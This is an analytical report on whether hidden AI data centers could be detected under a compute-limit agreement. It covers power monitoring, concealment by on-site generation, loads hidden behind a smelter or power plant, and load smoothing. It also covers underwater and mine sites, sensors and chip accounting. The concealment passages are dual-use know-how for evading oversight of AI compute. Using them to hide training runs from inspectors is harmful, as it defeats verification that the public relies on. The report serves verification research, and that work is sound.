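Outsiders can also see substations and overhead lines in good satellite images. The state can't alter a foreign satellite's images, though it can change what is on the ground. A 22-kilovolt distribution line typically carries about 10 MW, so a 100 MW site needs a high-voltage connection and large transformers, while a 10 MW site can often use the same lines as its neighbours on an industrial estate. The equipment shows the most power a site could draw, which may be much more than it uses.

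Other signs from outside are weaker. Nighttime satellite images show street lamps and lit windows, but a windowless building full of chips gives off little light, however much power it uses. Emissions can show that a power station is running, but a data center on the grid draws from many stations, so nobody could trace its share of the emissions. Emissions and fuel deliveries are useful mainly when the owner generates power on site.

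### Hiding the load

An owner can keep a data center's power use out of the utility's records by generating electricity off the grid, so Koopmanschap and Barten regard concealment from power monitoring as relatively straightforward at any size. But on-site generation creates other signs, which are large at 100 MW.

A gas turbine or diesel engine turns perhaps 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so it must burn 250 MW of fuel to supply 100 MW. All of that energy ends up as heat, so the site gives off two and a half times as much heat as it would on grid power. The site needs about 600,000 cubic metres of natural gas a day, delivered by pipeline, or about 600,000 litres of diesel, delivered by 20 tanker trucks. Burning the gas releases about 1,200 tonnes of carbon dioxide a day. A large coal station emits more than 30 times as much, so the plume alone might not attract attention. For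 a 10 MW site, all these figures are a tenth as large, and two tanker trucks a day would look normal at many factories.

xAI's Colossus 2, near Memphis, is an example of on-site generation that nobody hid. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale*, reports that the company installed gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. Epoch AI's analysts could see from satellite images that xAI had finished battery facilities there and connected the turbines. Epoch AI also thinks that xAI may have deployed turbines before it had permits for them, in which case a searcher who relied on paperwork would have been late. But the analysts already knew where the data center was, and Elon Musk had announced that 110,000 of its Nvidia chips were running.

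A state could present its turbines as an ordinary power station. But ordinary stations send electricity out through transmission lines, so a station that burned gas around the clock and had no lines leaving it would look strange. The missing lines will be a weaker clue in countries where data centers often generate their own power. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is starting with gas power generated on site, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that policies encouraging on-site generation will make it look normal.

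Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility of covert nuclear power, noting that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. A naval reactor runs for years without refuelling and has no exhaust plume, so it would lack most of the signs of a gas turbine. It would still release at least twice as much waste heat as electricity, and only a handful of countries have such reactors.

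An owner could instead draw on the supply of an existing industrial user, which would make detection depend even more on the data center's size. A smelter uses about 14 MWh of electricity for each tonne of aluminium, so one that produces 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 MW. A 100 MW data center behind the same meter would add an eighth to that. The smelter would then appear to use almost 16 MWh a tonne, which is above the usual range of roughly 13 to 15. A 10 MW data center would raise the figure only to 14.2, which would not stand out. Only someone who knew how much aluminium the smelter really produced could detect even the larger discrepancy, and the state may control that figure too.

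Wasil and colleagues mention placing a data center inside a power plant, where it needs no line from the grid. A coal station normally uses 5 to 8% of its output for its own pumps, fans and other equipment. At a 1 GW station, a 10 MW data center would use 1% of the output and would not stand out from that normal use, while a 100 MW one would use 10%, more than doubling the station's own consumption.

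Load smoothing changes when a data center draws power. To look like a factory with a day shift, a 100 MW data center might draw 150 MW for 12 hours and 50 MW for the other 12. It would need batteries that store 600 MWh, or about 150 units the size of a shipping container, which satellites could see. Slowing the chips to a third of their power at night would avoid the batteries but give up about a third of the computing. The owner would have reason to take either measure only if they feared that someone would see hourly records. Hiding the one-second training cycle from a fast meter is harder. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the only disguise that worked well needed roughly two to four times as much computation to train a small model to the same standard.

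Koopmanschap and Barten rate power monitoring as effective for undisguised sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, partly effective at 10,000 and 1,000, and ineffective at 100. With active concealment, they expect it to work only partly at 100,000 and to fail at the smaller sizes. These ratings are judgements that no experiment has tested, but the smelter and power plant examples are consistent with them. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect power monitoring to detect some sites that satellite images miss, but disguising a site as a smelter or other factory would weaken both methods.

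### Searches for illegal cryptocurrency mines

Police and utilities in several countries search for people who steal electricity to mine cryptocurrency. These searches are the closest thing to a real test of detection through electricity use, because the owners try to hide and their machines use power much like AI servers do. A modern mining machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so the number of machines police seize gives a rough estimate of a site's load.

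Malaysia has run the largest search. According to The Block's *Malaysia uncovers $1 billion in power theft losses from illegal crypto mining* (2025), the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, identified 13,827 premises that stole power for mining between 2020 and August 2025, at a cost of RM4.57 billion ($1.1 billion). It responded with smart-meter monitoring and a database of suspects. Recorded cases rose from 610 in 2018 to 2,397 in 2024, according to Antena 3's *Cum fură minerii ilegali de Bitcoin curent*, though part of the rise may be due to more searching.

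Malaysian authorities use more than meters to find illegal Bitcoin miners. *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* (Ngo, 2025) describes drones that look for unusual heat and handheld sensors that detect abnormal power use. Some investigations began when neighbours complained about strange birdsong, which turned out to be recordings that miners played to cover the noise of their machines. *Johor police arrest three, seize 71 Bitcoin mining machines* (Malay Mail, 2026) reports that police and the utility traced one group to three houses and a shop in the southern state of Johor.

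Thai Examiner's *Electricity firm lost 280 million baht in stolen power to organised crime* (2026) describes a case in Thailand that began when Provincial Electricity Authority engineers noticed unusual consumption at several warehouses. Cryptocurrency miners had tapped a 22-kilovolt line ahead of the meters, so almost nothing appeared on their bills. The Department of Special Investigation's *DSI conducted further investigation for Chinese grey capital* (2026) covers three larger networks that Thai investigators broke up in 2025. Infopro54's *Девять нелегальных майнинг-ферм выявили в Новосибирской области в 2025 году* (2026) reports that a grid company found nine illegal mines in Russia's Novosibirsk region, including one in a container at a car breaker's yard.

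| Search | Found | Estimated average load | Time running before the raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, 2022 to May 2026 | 75,578 machines in 3,049 raids | 0.09 MW per raid | Not reported |
| Johor, July 2026 | 71 machines at 4 premises | 0.06 MW per site | About a month |
| Thailand, 2025 | More than 6,390 machines in 3 networks | 7.5 MW per network | Not reported |
| Thailand, July 2026 | About 1,900 machines in 2 warehouses | 3.3 MW per site | More than a year |
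| Novosibirsk, 2025 | 9 mines, over 4 million kWh | 0.05 MW per mine, if they ran all year | Not reported |

The 2026 Thai case offers a check on these estimates. At about 4 baht per kWh, the stolen electricity comes to 70 million kWh, and 1,900 machines at 3.5 kilowatts would use that much in about 14 months.

Most of the Malaysian and Russian mines drew less than 0.1 MW, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten see no distinguishing power signature. The utilities could find them because the miners stole the electricity. A utility can compare the power it sends down a line with the power its customers' meters record. If it sends 1,000 kilowatts, the meters add up to 850 and normal losses account for 50, someone is taking 100 kilowatts without paying. The press reports don't explain which readings revealed the Thai warehouses, but this comparison works even when a thief bypasses the meter.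 It would not reveal a hidden data center that paid for its electricity.

The counts also can't be used to calculate a detection probability, because nobody knows how many mines the searchers missed. VietnamPlus' *Bitcoin mining power theft causes great losses for Malaysia* quotes a deputy minister's estimate that Malaysia loses RM700 million a year to the theft. Tenaga Nasional's total works out to about RM800 million a year, so years of raids don't seem to have reduced the theft much. At the price per kWh implied by the Johor case, RM700 million would buy roughly 200 MW of continuous supply for a year. That is enough to run about 200,000 H100-equivalents, but the stolen power is spread over many small sites.

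Bitcoin mines can also last longer when the people who keep the electricity records help to hide them. Thailand's Department of Special Investigation sent cases involving seven electricity authority officials to the country's anti-corruption commission. MGR Online's *ค้นบ้านพักเจ้าหน้าที่ระดับสูง กฟภ. เอื้อประโยชน์แก๊งขุดเหมืองบิตคอยน์เถื่อน* (2026) reports that investigators suspect some staff of finding warehouses for the miners, arranging transformers and checking electrical loads in return for monthly payments of up to about 400,000 baht.

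These searches would therefore work best for finding a data center hidden in a foreign country, where an honest utility has its own reasons to look and the owner can't control the records. They would work poorly against a state that hides a site on its own grid. The engineers who noticed the Thai warehouses worked for a utility that was losing money. Engineers in a state program would be under orders to supply the site, and the government could pay the bill.

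## Underground and underwater data centers

A data center under rock or seawater has no roof, fans or cooling towers for a satellite to photograph, but it still has to bring in electricity and get rid of heat. Teague and colleagues calculated how far away the remaining signs of a large seabed site could be detected. They think a data center would be easier to hide in a mine or tunnel, but no one has published similar calculations for those sites.

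### Seabed data centers in operation

An underwater data center is a sealed steel capsule full of servers, with a cable to shore that carries power and data. In some designs, pumps push seawater through heat exchangers behind the server racks. In others, the servers sit in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity, and heat passes through the capsule's walls into the sea. Neither design needs the cooling equipment that satellite analysts look for.

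Microsoft built the first underwater data centers. It sank a single rack of servers off California for a few months in 2015, then a full-sized capsule off the Orkney Islands in Scotland from June 2018 to July 2020. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the second capsule was 12.2 metres long, drew 240 kW and held 864 servers, without AI chips, 36 metres down. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of a comparison group on land. Microsoft thinks the main reasons were that the capsule was filled with nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and that there were no people inside to bump into things. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that the project was no longer active.

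Highlander, a Beijing company, now runs the only commercial underwater data centers through its subsidiary HiCloud. It placed its first commercial module off the southern island of Hainan in 2023 and added a second, with 400 servers, in February 2025. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Data hubs advance digital economy*, report a plan for 100 modules. HiCloud hasn't disclosed the hardware inside, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China's underwater data center expanded*. Teague and colleagues found a planned total of 2 × 10^18 operations a second for all 100 modules. If HiCloud is counting 16-bit operations, that is only about 2,000 H100-equivalents.

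HiCloud's newer site, beside a wind farm 10 km off Shanghai, has a first phase of 2.3 MW and a planned total of 24 MW. Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026) reports that construction of the second phase is expected to begin later that year. Some press reports give the planned total as if it were already running, including Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*, which describes full commercial operation at 24 MW. Reports also disagree about whether the servers are 10 or 35 metres down.

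The table shows how many H100 chips each site could power, at 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Site | Power | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|
| Natick, 2018–2020 | 0.24 MW | 160–240 |
| Shanghai, first phase | 2.3 MW | 1,500–2,300 |
| Shanghai, as planned | 24 MW | 16,000–24,000 |
| Scenario in Teague and colleagues | 150–200 MW | 100,000 |

The scenario is at least 65 times as large as anything HiCloud is known to run at Shanghai. Teague and colleagues exclude Shanghai from their analysis because it isn't fully submerged. Its power equipment sits on a 32-metre steel platform above the server cabin, which makes maintenance much cheaper but makes the site visible from the air.

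### Power, cooling and repairs

Teague and colleagues see no serious obstacle to powering or cooling 100,000 H100s underwater. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts between countries, several times what such a data center would need. Seawater makes cooling easier than on land, and in Microsoft's first test, cooling took only 3% of the total power.

Their power estimate is probably too high for a site built with current chips. They raise it from 150 to 200 MW to allow for newer chips such as Nvidia's B200, but newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* lists a site, probably using B200s, with 51,000 H100-equivalents and 42 MW for computing. At that ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 82 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects 265,000 H100-equivalents on 92 MW by the end of 2026, or 35 MW per 100,000. A lower-power site would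 give off less heat and noise.

The network would be harder to build. One published design for 8,192 chips uses 292 large switches, and a 100,000-chip cluster would need many times more. Copper cables between racks reach about 3 metres and the usual optical cables about 50 metres, so the racks must stand close together. Teague and colleagues picture 75 to 100 2 MW capsules, placed 15 to 30 metres apart over 1.7 to 9 hectares of seabed. They think a state willing to pay could solve the networking problem.

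They consider repairs the main obstacle, because technicians can't reseat connectors or clean optical fibres inside a sealed capsule. Their best evidence is the 419 interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training, mentioned earlier. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Nitrogen might reduce chip failures, as it seems to have done at Natick, but it wouldn't reduce faults in the optical connections.

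An interruption doesn't always need a repair, because software can often restart the run without the faulty server. Teague and colleagues don't say how many of the 419 needed a technician. A pessimistic assumption gives an upper limit on the damage. Suppose every interruption permanently disabled one eight-chip server. Meta's cluster had 2,048 servers, so it would have lost about 20% of them in 54 days. At the same rate, 100,000 H100s would suffer the following losses without repairs, using the training times given earlier:

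| Training run | Time at full strength | Servers lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 2.9 days | about 1% |
| 10^26 operations | 29 days | about 12% |
| 10^27 operations | 289 days | about 70% |

How much repairs matter therefore depends on the compute threshold. Under a limit of 10^25 operations, a violator could finish a prohibited run before failures mattered much, even on this pessimistic assumption. A run of 10^27 would need regular servicing or a very large stock of spares. Teague and colleagues had long runs in mind when they concluded that only a wealthy state that valued secrecy above cost would choose the seabed, so their conclusion is less convincing for proposals with lower limits.

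### Warming at the sea surface

Satellites can measure the temperature of the sea surface, so Teague and colleagues calculated how much a large site would warm it. They treat the current as a stream that picks up all the site's heat as it flows past:

warming = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × current speed × width of the site × depth over which the heat mixes)

They assume a heat output of 200 MW, a heat capacity for water of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres. With a current of 0.17 m/s, the water warms by 0.3 °C. Natural temperature variation in the calmer parts of the ocean has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 °C, so they conclude that a satellite probably wouldn't detect the site in faster currents.

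The 0.17 m/s figure is for the narrowest layout and the highest power. If the same site were 300 metres wide, it would need a current of only about 0.06 m/s, and a compact 35 MW site would need about 0.05 m/s. For a lake or sheltered inlet with a current of 0.005 m/s, they calculate a temperature rise of about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when warm water stays in the top 10 metres. They conclude that heat is hardest to hide in the places where building in secret looks easiest.

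Natural variation limits detection less than this comparison implies. The weather warms and cools a patch of sea at random, but a data center warms the same patch every day, so a searcher could average many images. If the variation were independent from one image to the next, averaging 25 images would reduce it from 0.3 °C to 0.06 °C. But the Landsat-8 satellite passes over each place only every 16 days and clouds spoil many of its images, so collecting 25 usable ones could take more than a year. Tides also move the warm water. Averaging would be more useful for checking a suspected site than for searching a coastline.

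Measurements from real sites are consistent with the calculation but come from much smaller or much larger sources. Scientific American's *China Is Putting Data Centers in the Ocean to Keep Them Cool* quotes Microsoft's researchers as saying that a Natick capsule warmed the water a few metres downstream by "a few thousandths of a degree" at most. The formula gives about 0.0035 °C for a 240 kW capsule in a 0.5 m/s current flowing past its side. HiCloud says that a test capsule in the Pearl River warmed the surrounding water by less than one degree in 2020. Researchers have used satellites to track warm water for up to 100 km from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant, which releases its waste heat at the surface. The plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and probably twice that in waste heat, at least 50 times as much as the scenario.

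### Listening for transformers

Electrical transformers hum at twice the frequency of the power supply, which is 100 Hz in China and 120 Hz in the United States. A hydrophone, or underwater microphone, can pick up a hum like this because low notes travel well in water. Teague and colleagues estimated its loudness from an industry standard for transformers on land:

1. A transformer of the right size produces 60 to 61 decibels in air, on a scale that discounts low notes. Removing the discount gives 72 to 80.
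2. Underwater sound uses a different reference pressure, and water carries sound differently from air. Converting adds about 61.5 decibels.
3. The capsule's hull blocks 15 to 25 decibels.
4. Adding 75 to 100 capsules together raises the total by 19 to 20.

The resulting hum is 127 to 147 decibels one metre from the source. Sound spreading through shallow water loses about 15 × log10(r) decibels over r metres. A hydrophone can pick out the hum down to about 75 decibels, so the sound could lose 52 to 72 decibels and still be detected, which corresponds to a range of 3 to 60 km. Teague and colleagues narrow this to a working range of 5 to 20 km, because the formula understates losses over long distances in shallow water.

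Teague and colleagues put the uncertainty in the loudness at 15 decibels either way. In their formula, 15 decibels changes the range by a factor of ten, so the true range could be under a kilometre. They used a background noise level from deep water, and coasts are usually noisier, which also shortens the range. A 35 MW site would have about 18 capsules and be 6 or 7 decibels quieter, so a hydrophone would need to be within roughly 2 to 7 km. The estimate also assumes that the site runs on alternating current, but the long-distance cables that show the power supply is feasible carry direct current. Teague and colleagues didn't estimate the noise of a site supplied that way.

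A searcher whose hydrophone picked up the hum might not know what it was. Ships' generators, oil platforms, pumping stations and wind farms all produce sound at the same frequency, and a single offshore wind turbine is louder than the hum, at about 156 decibels. To identify a data center, analysts would have to show that the source never moved, study its higher frequencies and check that no one had declared an installation there.

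Hydrophones would also have to be close to shore. The US Navy's submarine listening network relies on a layer of deep water, typically 600 to 1,200 metres down, that carries sound for hundreds of kilometres. A data center 35 metres down on a coastal shelf is outside that layer. Foreign ships could listen from beyond the 22 km limit of a state's territorial waters, but a site 10 km offshore would be about 12 km inside that limit, so they could hear it only if the true detection distance is in the upper half of the working range. Monitoring China's mainland coast of about 15,000 km would take roughly 400 to 1,500 sensors closer to shore, each covering 10 to 40 km. Air-dropped sensors of the kind navies use last about eight hours.

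Small underwater drones with sonar could confirm a hydrophone detection by imaging the seabed. A drone that moves at 1.5 m/s and scans a strip 200 metres wide covers about one square kilometre an hour. At that rate, a single drone would need about 43 years to scan the Yellow Sea, but it could check a suspected site in an afternoon.

The coastal state would probably detect such drones. Teague and colleagues therefore recommend that an agreement explicitly allow hydrophones and drone surveys in places where parties might build. They think refusing such a clause would raise suspicion, although a navy would have other reasons to keep foreign sensors away from its submarine bases.

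### Shipyards and cable ships

A large underwater site should be easiest to detect during construction, when the owner needs dozens of pressure-resistant capsules, a heavy power cable to shore and crane barges to lower everything. Teague and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 shipyards worldwide could make the capsules, and say satellites could watch those yards for unusual production. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle a cable for hundreds of megawatts. Most ships broadcast their position by radio, and satellite radar can spot those that stop broadcasting. Governments already use this method to enforce sanctions and fishing rules.

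The limit on shipyards may be weaker than it looks. Teague and colleagues base it on the 14 to 17 countries that can build full-sized submarines. But submarines dive hundreds of metres, while a data center at 35 metres has to withstand only about 3.5 atmospheres of extra pressure, though Natick's capsule did come from the French naval shipbuilder Naval Group. The American company Subsea Cloud proposes to fill its capsules with liquid at the same pressure as the sea, so that the walls need little strength. Teague and colleagues found no independent evidence that any of Subsea Cloud's data centers are running. They also expect that factories could eventually mass-produce capsules, which would make shipyards less useful to watch.

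Cable ships are a stronger clue for a 150 MW site than for a small one. Zhang (2026), in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*, reports that the Shanghai site uses two 35-kilovolt cables. Offshore wind farms connect their turbines with similar cables, so a ship laying one near a wind farm would attract little attention. Teague and colleagues acknowledge that cable work wouldn't stand out if it resembled commercial activity or finished before an agreement began. They expect repair ships to keep returning to a large site, but a site used for short training runs may need very little repair.

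These estimates are all theoretical. Nobody has tested whether searchers could find a sunken capsule of AI chips, and HiCloud's sites can't serve as a test because they were public from the start.

### Data centers in mines

Companies already run much larger data centers underground than underwater. The largest of these examples is the Lefdal Mine Datacenter, in a former mine on Norway's west coast. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW* describes an increase in its power supply from 20 to 80 MW. The site houses Olivia, Norway's most powerful supercomputer, which researchers use for AI (HPE, 2025).

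| Site | Former use | Capacity | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lefdal, Norway | Mine | 80 MW | Fjord water at 8 °C |
| Green Mountain, Norway | NATO ammunition store | 25 MW | Fjord water |
| Intacture, Italy | Dolomite mine, still working | 0.8 MW, 6 MW planned | Cool rock chambers at 12 °C |

Lefdal's 80 MW would run about 53,000 to 80,000 H100s, or perhaps 200,000 H100-equivalents with the newest chips. Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* puts the site's existing underground floor area at 120,000 square metres, enough for 600,000 H100-equivalents at the density Koopmanschap and Barten assume (2,000 square metres per 10,000). Power and cooling therefore limit the site's capacity more than space does.

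Technicians can drive into a mine and replace parts as they would in any other data center, so mines largely avoid the repair problem that dominates the underwater study. Mines can also be cheap. A Lefdal manager told Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month* that using the former mine costs the company 40 to 50% as much as building above ground. An underwater site makes economic sense mainly for someone with something to hide, but a company might choose a mine for cost, cooling or physical security. Finding that a state keeps servers underground would therefore be weak evidence of a violation.

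Lefdal's owners put its transformers in separate halls deep inside the mountain to protect them from intruders and drones, and the cooling equipment is also inside. Two of the three features that Epoch AI's analysts look for, cooling units and a substation, are therefore underground, even though the owners advertise the site. The power line, road and entrance remain outside, as they would at a working mine.

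No underground data center of several hundred megawatts is publicly known to have been built. Head Topics' *AI Data Center ใต้ดินไทย* describes an American proposal for a 1,000 MW facility beneath about five hectares. In the article, Thai engineer Methangkorn Charoensuk warns that the proposal's claims about heat removal and cost still need proof.

### Getting heat out of a mountain

An underground data center has to release its heat into water or air because rock conducts heat slowly. In a month, warmth spreads only a metre or two into a tunnel wall. A 100 MW site running for 29 days would need about 3 million square metres of rock surface, warmed by 20 °C, to absorb its heat. That is 25 times the floor area of Lefdal.

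Water cooling needs the smallest openings. Removing 100 MW of heat with a 10 °C rise in water temperature takes 2.4 cubic metres of water a second, which a single pipe about 1.2 metres across can carry at 2 m/s. Lefdal uses water cooling on a similar scale, with 12 heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, according to BeBeez. It lies below sea level, so fjord water reaches the heat exchangers with little pumping.

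The pipe would be hard to see, especially if it opened underwater. The warm water is a better clue because it comes out in one place rather than from 100 scattered capsules. Diluting it to 0.3 °C above its surroundings would take about 80 cubic metres of water a second, slightly more than the average flow of the Thames as it enters London. A large river or a fjord with a good current could provide that, but a small river couldn't. Other sites also release warm water, and Welt der Wunder reports that Lefdal supplies some of its own to salmon farms.

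A site without a river or coast nearby would have to cool with air, which needs much larger openings. A 100 MW site would need the 4,100 cubic metres a second calculated earlier. At 10 m/s, that would fill eight exhaust shafts, each 8 metres across, and the site would need eight more for intake. Large mines typically ventilate with hundreds of cubic metres a second, so this would look unusual even in a mining district. The exhaust would also be 20 °C warmer than the intake air, which a thermal camera might show at the mouths of the shafts. A 10 MW site would need only one exhaust shaft and one intake shaft of that size, which many ordinary mines have.

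By this arithmetic, a searcher looking for a 100 MW underground site could shorten the list of candidates considerably by concentrating on places near large bodies of water and on mines with far more ventilation than they need. The same approach would hardly shorten the list for a 10 MW site.

### How much rock

An owner who can't use an existing mine has to excavate rock and dispose of it. Three comparisons give a rough volume for 100 MW. At Intacture, in northern Italy, builders removed 63,000 cubic metres of rock for a planned 6 MW, according to ServerNews' *Всё под рукой*, which scales to about 1 million cubic metres. A hall at Green Mountain uses 1,800 square metres for 2.5 MW, a capacity the company planned to double, as Digitalisation World's *Green Mountain expands its mountain hall data centre in Norway* reports. With an 8-metre ceiling, that scales to 290,000 to 580,000 cubic metres.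 The denser layout that Koopmanschap and Barten assume gives 160,000 cubic metres, excluding access tunnels and space for cooling equipment.

Building an underground data center would probably require excavating about 200,000 to 1 million cubic metres of rock. Once broken, the rock would take up about 50% more space. Piled 10 metres high, it would cover 3 to 15 hectares, enough to be visible even in free Sentinel-2 images. Removing it over two years would take about 30 to 140 truckloads a day.

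These volumes would stand out in an empty valley but not at a large mine, since a mine that digs 5 million tonnes a year removes a million cubic metres of rock in about six months. Road, railway and hydroelectric projects also produce heaps this large. An owner who reuses existing chambers produces almost no rock. Workers at Green Mountain turned a bare cave into a working data hall in nine months.

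### Sensing through the ground

Geophysical methods measure the effects of an underground space or of the machines inside it. Koopmanschap and Barten briefly discuss vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from cooling equipment and computers. They call geophysical sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool", because the sensors have to be near the site. They think it would be especially useful for underground facilities, but do not estimate how large a facility must be for it to work.

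In an active seismic survey, a team strikes or shakes the ground and records the echoes on a line of sensors. A hollow space reflects the waves differently from solid rock. In a passive survey, the team only records existing vibrations, from blasting and drilling during construction or from fans, pumps and compressors afterwards. A passive survey can distinguish a running site from an abandoned mine, but working mines also run fans and pumps day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten add that damping the vibrations could defeat the method.

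Gravity surveys measure the slightly weaker pull above a hollow space. A cavity with the volume estimated above, centred 100 metres down, would reduce gravity at the surface by at most about 0.4 to 1.8 milligals (a milligal is roughly a millionth of normal gravity). Good field instruments can measure changes of about 0.01 milligals, so a team directly above the site could probably detect it. An aircraft a kilometre higher would be about 11 times as far from the cavity, and the signal would be about 120 times weaker, far below the roughly 1 milligal that an airborne survey can usually measure. A gravity survey also wouldn't show whether a hall was empty or full of chips, so it would add little at an old mine with known chambers.

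Electromagnetic methods measure how the ground reflects or conducts electrical signals. Ground-penetrating radar gives the sharpest images, but it reaches only tens of metres in dry rock and a few metres in wet clay. Lower-frequency signals go deeper but produce blurrier images. The magnetic field from a site's own power cables can also pass through rock, but the fields from the three wires of an ordinary supply largely cancel out, and other power lines create a similar field.

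Past tunnel discoveries suggest that information from people has been more useful than sensors. South Korea has found four North Korean tunnels under the border, in 1974, 1975, 1978 and 1990. A patrol found the first after noticing steam rising from the ground. A defector's information and an underground explosion that the South Koreans detected helped them find the third. American authorities have found more than 200 tunnels under the border with Mexico since 1990, mostly through informants, investigations and luck. In 2022, a new gravity sensor from the University of Birmingham detected a tunnel about 2 metres across and a metre below the surface, but the researchers already knew where it was.

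A 100 MW underground data center would give sensors much more to detect than a smuggling tunnel, which is a metre or two wide and has no large machines inside. But border guards know which strip of land to search for tunnels, while a treaty inspector might have to search a whole country. Secret underground nuclear sites such as Fordow in Iran are closer in size to a data center. A searcher would probably need a tip, a suspicious power line or an odd heap of rock first, and then permission to bring instruments onto the site.

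### Measured, calculated and unknown

No one has published an estimate of the probability of detecting an underground or underwater data center. The table separates quantities that owners or researchers have measured from those based only on calculation.

| | Seabed | Mines and tunnels |
|---|---|---|
| Measured, mostly by the owners | Power use and server failures at Natick; slight warming beside small capsules | Power capacity of working sites; rock removed at Intacture |
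| Calculated but untested | Surface warming from a large site; range of the transformer hum; losses without repairs | Water and air flows; rock removed for 100 MW; change in gravity above the site |
| Unknown | Noise of a running capsule of AI chips; how often it would need servicing; whether analysts could tell its construction from ordinary work at sea | Number of existing mines and caverns with enough power and water; how often sensors would find a hall of a given size and depth; false alarms at working mines |

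## Counting the AI chips whose location is unknown

Every AI chip in a hidden data center came from a factory, and very few factories can make one. A searcher can therefore start from the number of chips that exist and subtract those that have an explanation:

unaccounted chips = chips produced − chips traced to owners − chips broken or scrapped

The number of chips whose location is unknown sets an upper limit on how much computing power anyone could be hiding, whether under rock, under the sea or inside a factory. It includes chips in storage, which give off no heat. But it doesn't show where the chips are, and it is a small difference between large numbers that nobody knows exactly.

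Koopmanschap and Barten do this calculation with Epoch AI's data. They start with 20.2 million chips produced and subtract 15.7 million with an identified owner. That leaves 4.5 million, of which Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. They subtract nothing for broken chips. They expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving "on the order of a million chips". They treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

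### What the 20.2 million measures

Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but the unit is H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 25% of the world total, which implies a world total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is smaller. Epoch AI counts about 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at the Stargate site in Abilene as 250,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, a million H100-equivalents could be 400,000 chips.

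The total is for the end of 2025 and is already well out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips doubles every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's own AI chips, a tenth of the world total at the end of 2025. If the world's stock grows as fast as sales, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

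Epoch AI "traced" chips by estimating companies' purchases from financial data, not by following individual chips. Nvidia tells investors that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from a few large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, and financial analysts estimate each company's share. Epoch AI multiplies those shares by its estimate of Nvidia's total sales, then compares the results with what the companies spend on equipment. For example, it raised Meta's share for 2025 from about 11% to 13% because Meta's spending had grown quickly.

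| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 14.3 million | Shares of Nvidia's revenue; output of Google's and Amazon's own chips |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI | 0.85 million | Company filings on chips and power |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Capacity of its two Memphis sites |
| Customers in China | 1.12 million | Sales of chips for the Chinese market; estimated Huawei output |
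| Everyone else | 3.36 million | What remains |

The first three rows add up to the 15.7 million. Only for xAI does the evidence of ownership come from the sites themselves.

### Why a million is not the size of a hidden cluster

Epoch AI's ownership data doesn't include the location of chips, even by country, and its separate database of sites covers only an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power. Subtracting the 15.7 million chips therefore makes sense only if their owners would not help to hide them. That is a fair assumption about a smuggler, who can't use Microsoft's chips, but a poor one about a government that can order its own companies to cooperate. If Microsoft moved chips to a secret federal site, they would still count as Microsoft's, so the bound could be far too low for a violation by the United States.

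It is probably much too high for a private violator or a state without large chip owners of its own. Most of the 3.36 million in the last row presumably belongs to ordinary buyers, such as dozens of small cloud companies, businesses that buy their own servers, national laboratories and Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2025. Other buyers include projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which foreign governments promote and companies mostly own. Epoch AI has no complete breakdown. Getting from 4.5 million to one million would require tracing another 3.5 million, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not show how much of that could be traced.

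No single owner is likely to hold the whole remainder either. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia chips, had about 850,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The owner of a hidden cluster of a million would have had to buy more than that without being noticed. At Abilene's ratio of 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the computing equipment alone would draw about 1.2 GW, and the site would be nearly as large as Colossus 2, the biggest in Epoch AI's database. The remainder would be the same if those chips filled 100 sites of 10,000, each drawing a little over 10 MW, or if they were all in small companies' server rooms and none were hidden.

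### How a 5% error becomes a million chips

If factories made 5% more than Epoch AI estimates and all the extra went to unidentified buyers, production would rise from 20.2 million to 21.2 million, and the remainder from 4.5 million to 5.5 million. If factories made 5% less and the known owners' holdings stayed the same, the remainder would fall to 3.5 million. Either change is about as large as the one million that Koopmanschap and Barten give as a bound.

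In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from its "other" category, which inflated that category, and therefore the world total, by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Anyone searching the uncorrected data for hidden chips would have seen this excess in the category where hidden chips would appear.

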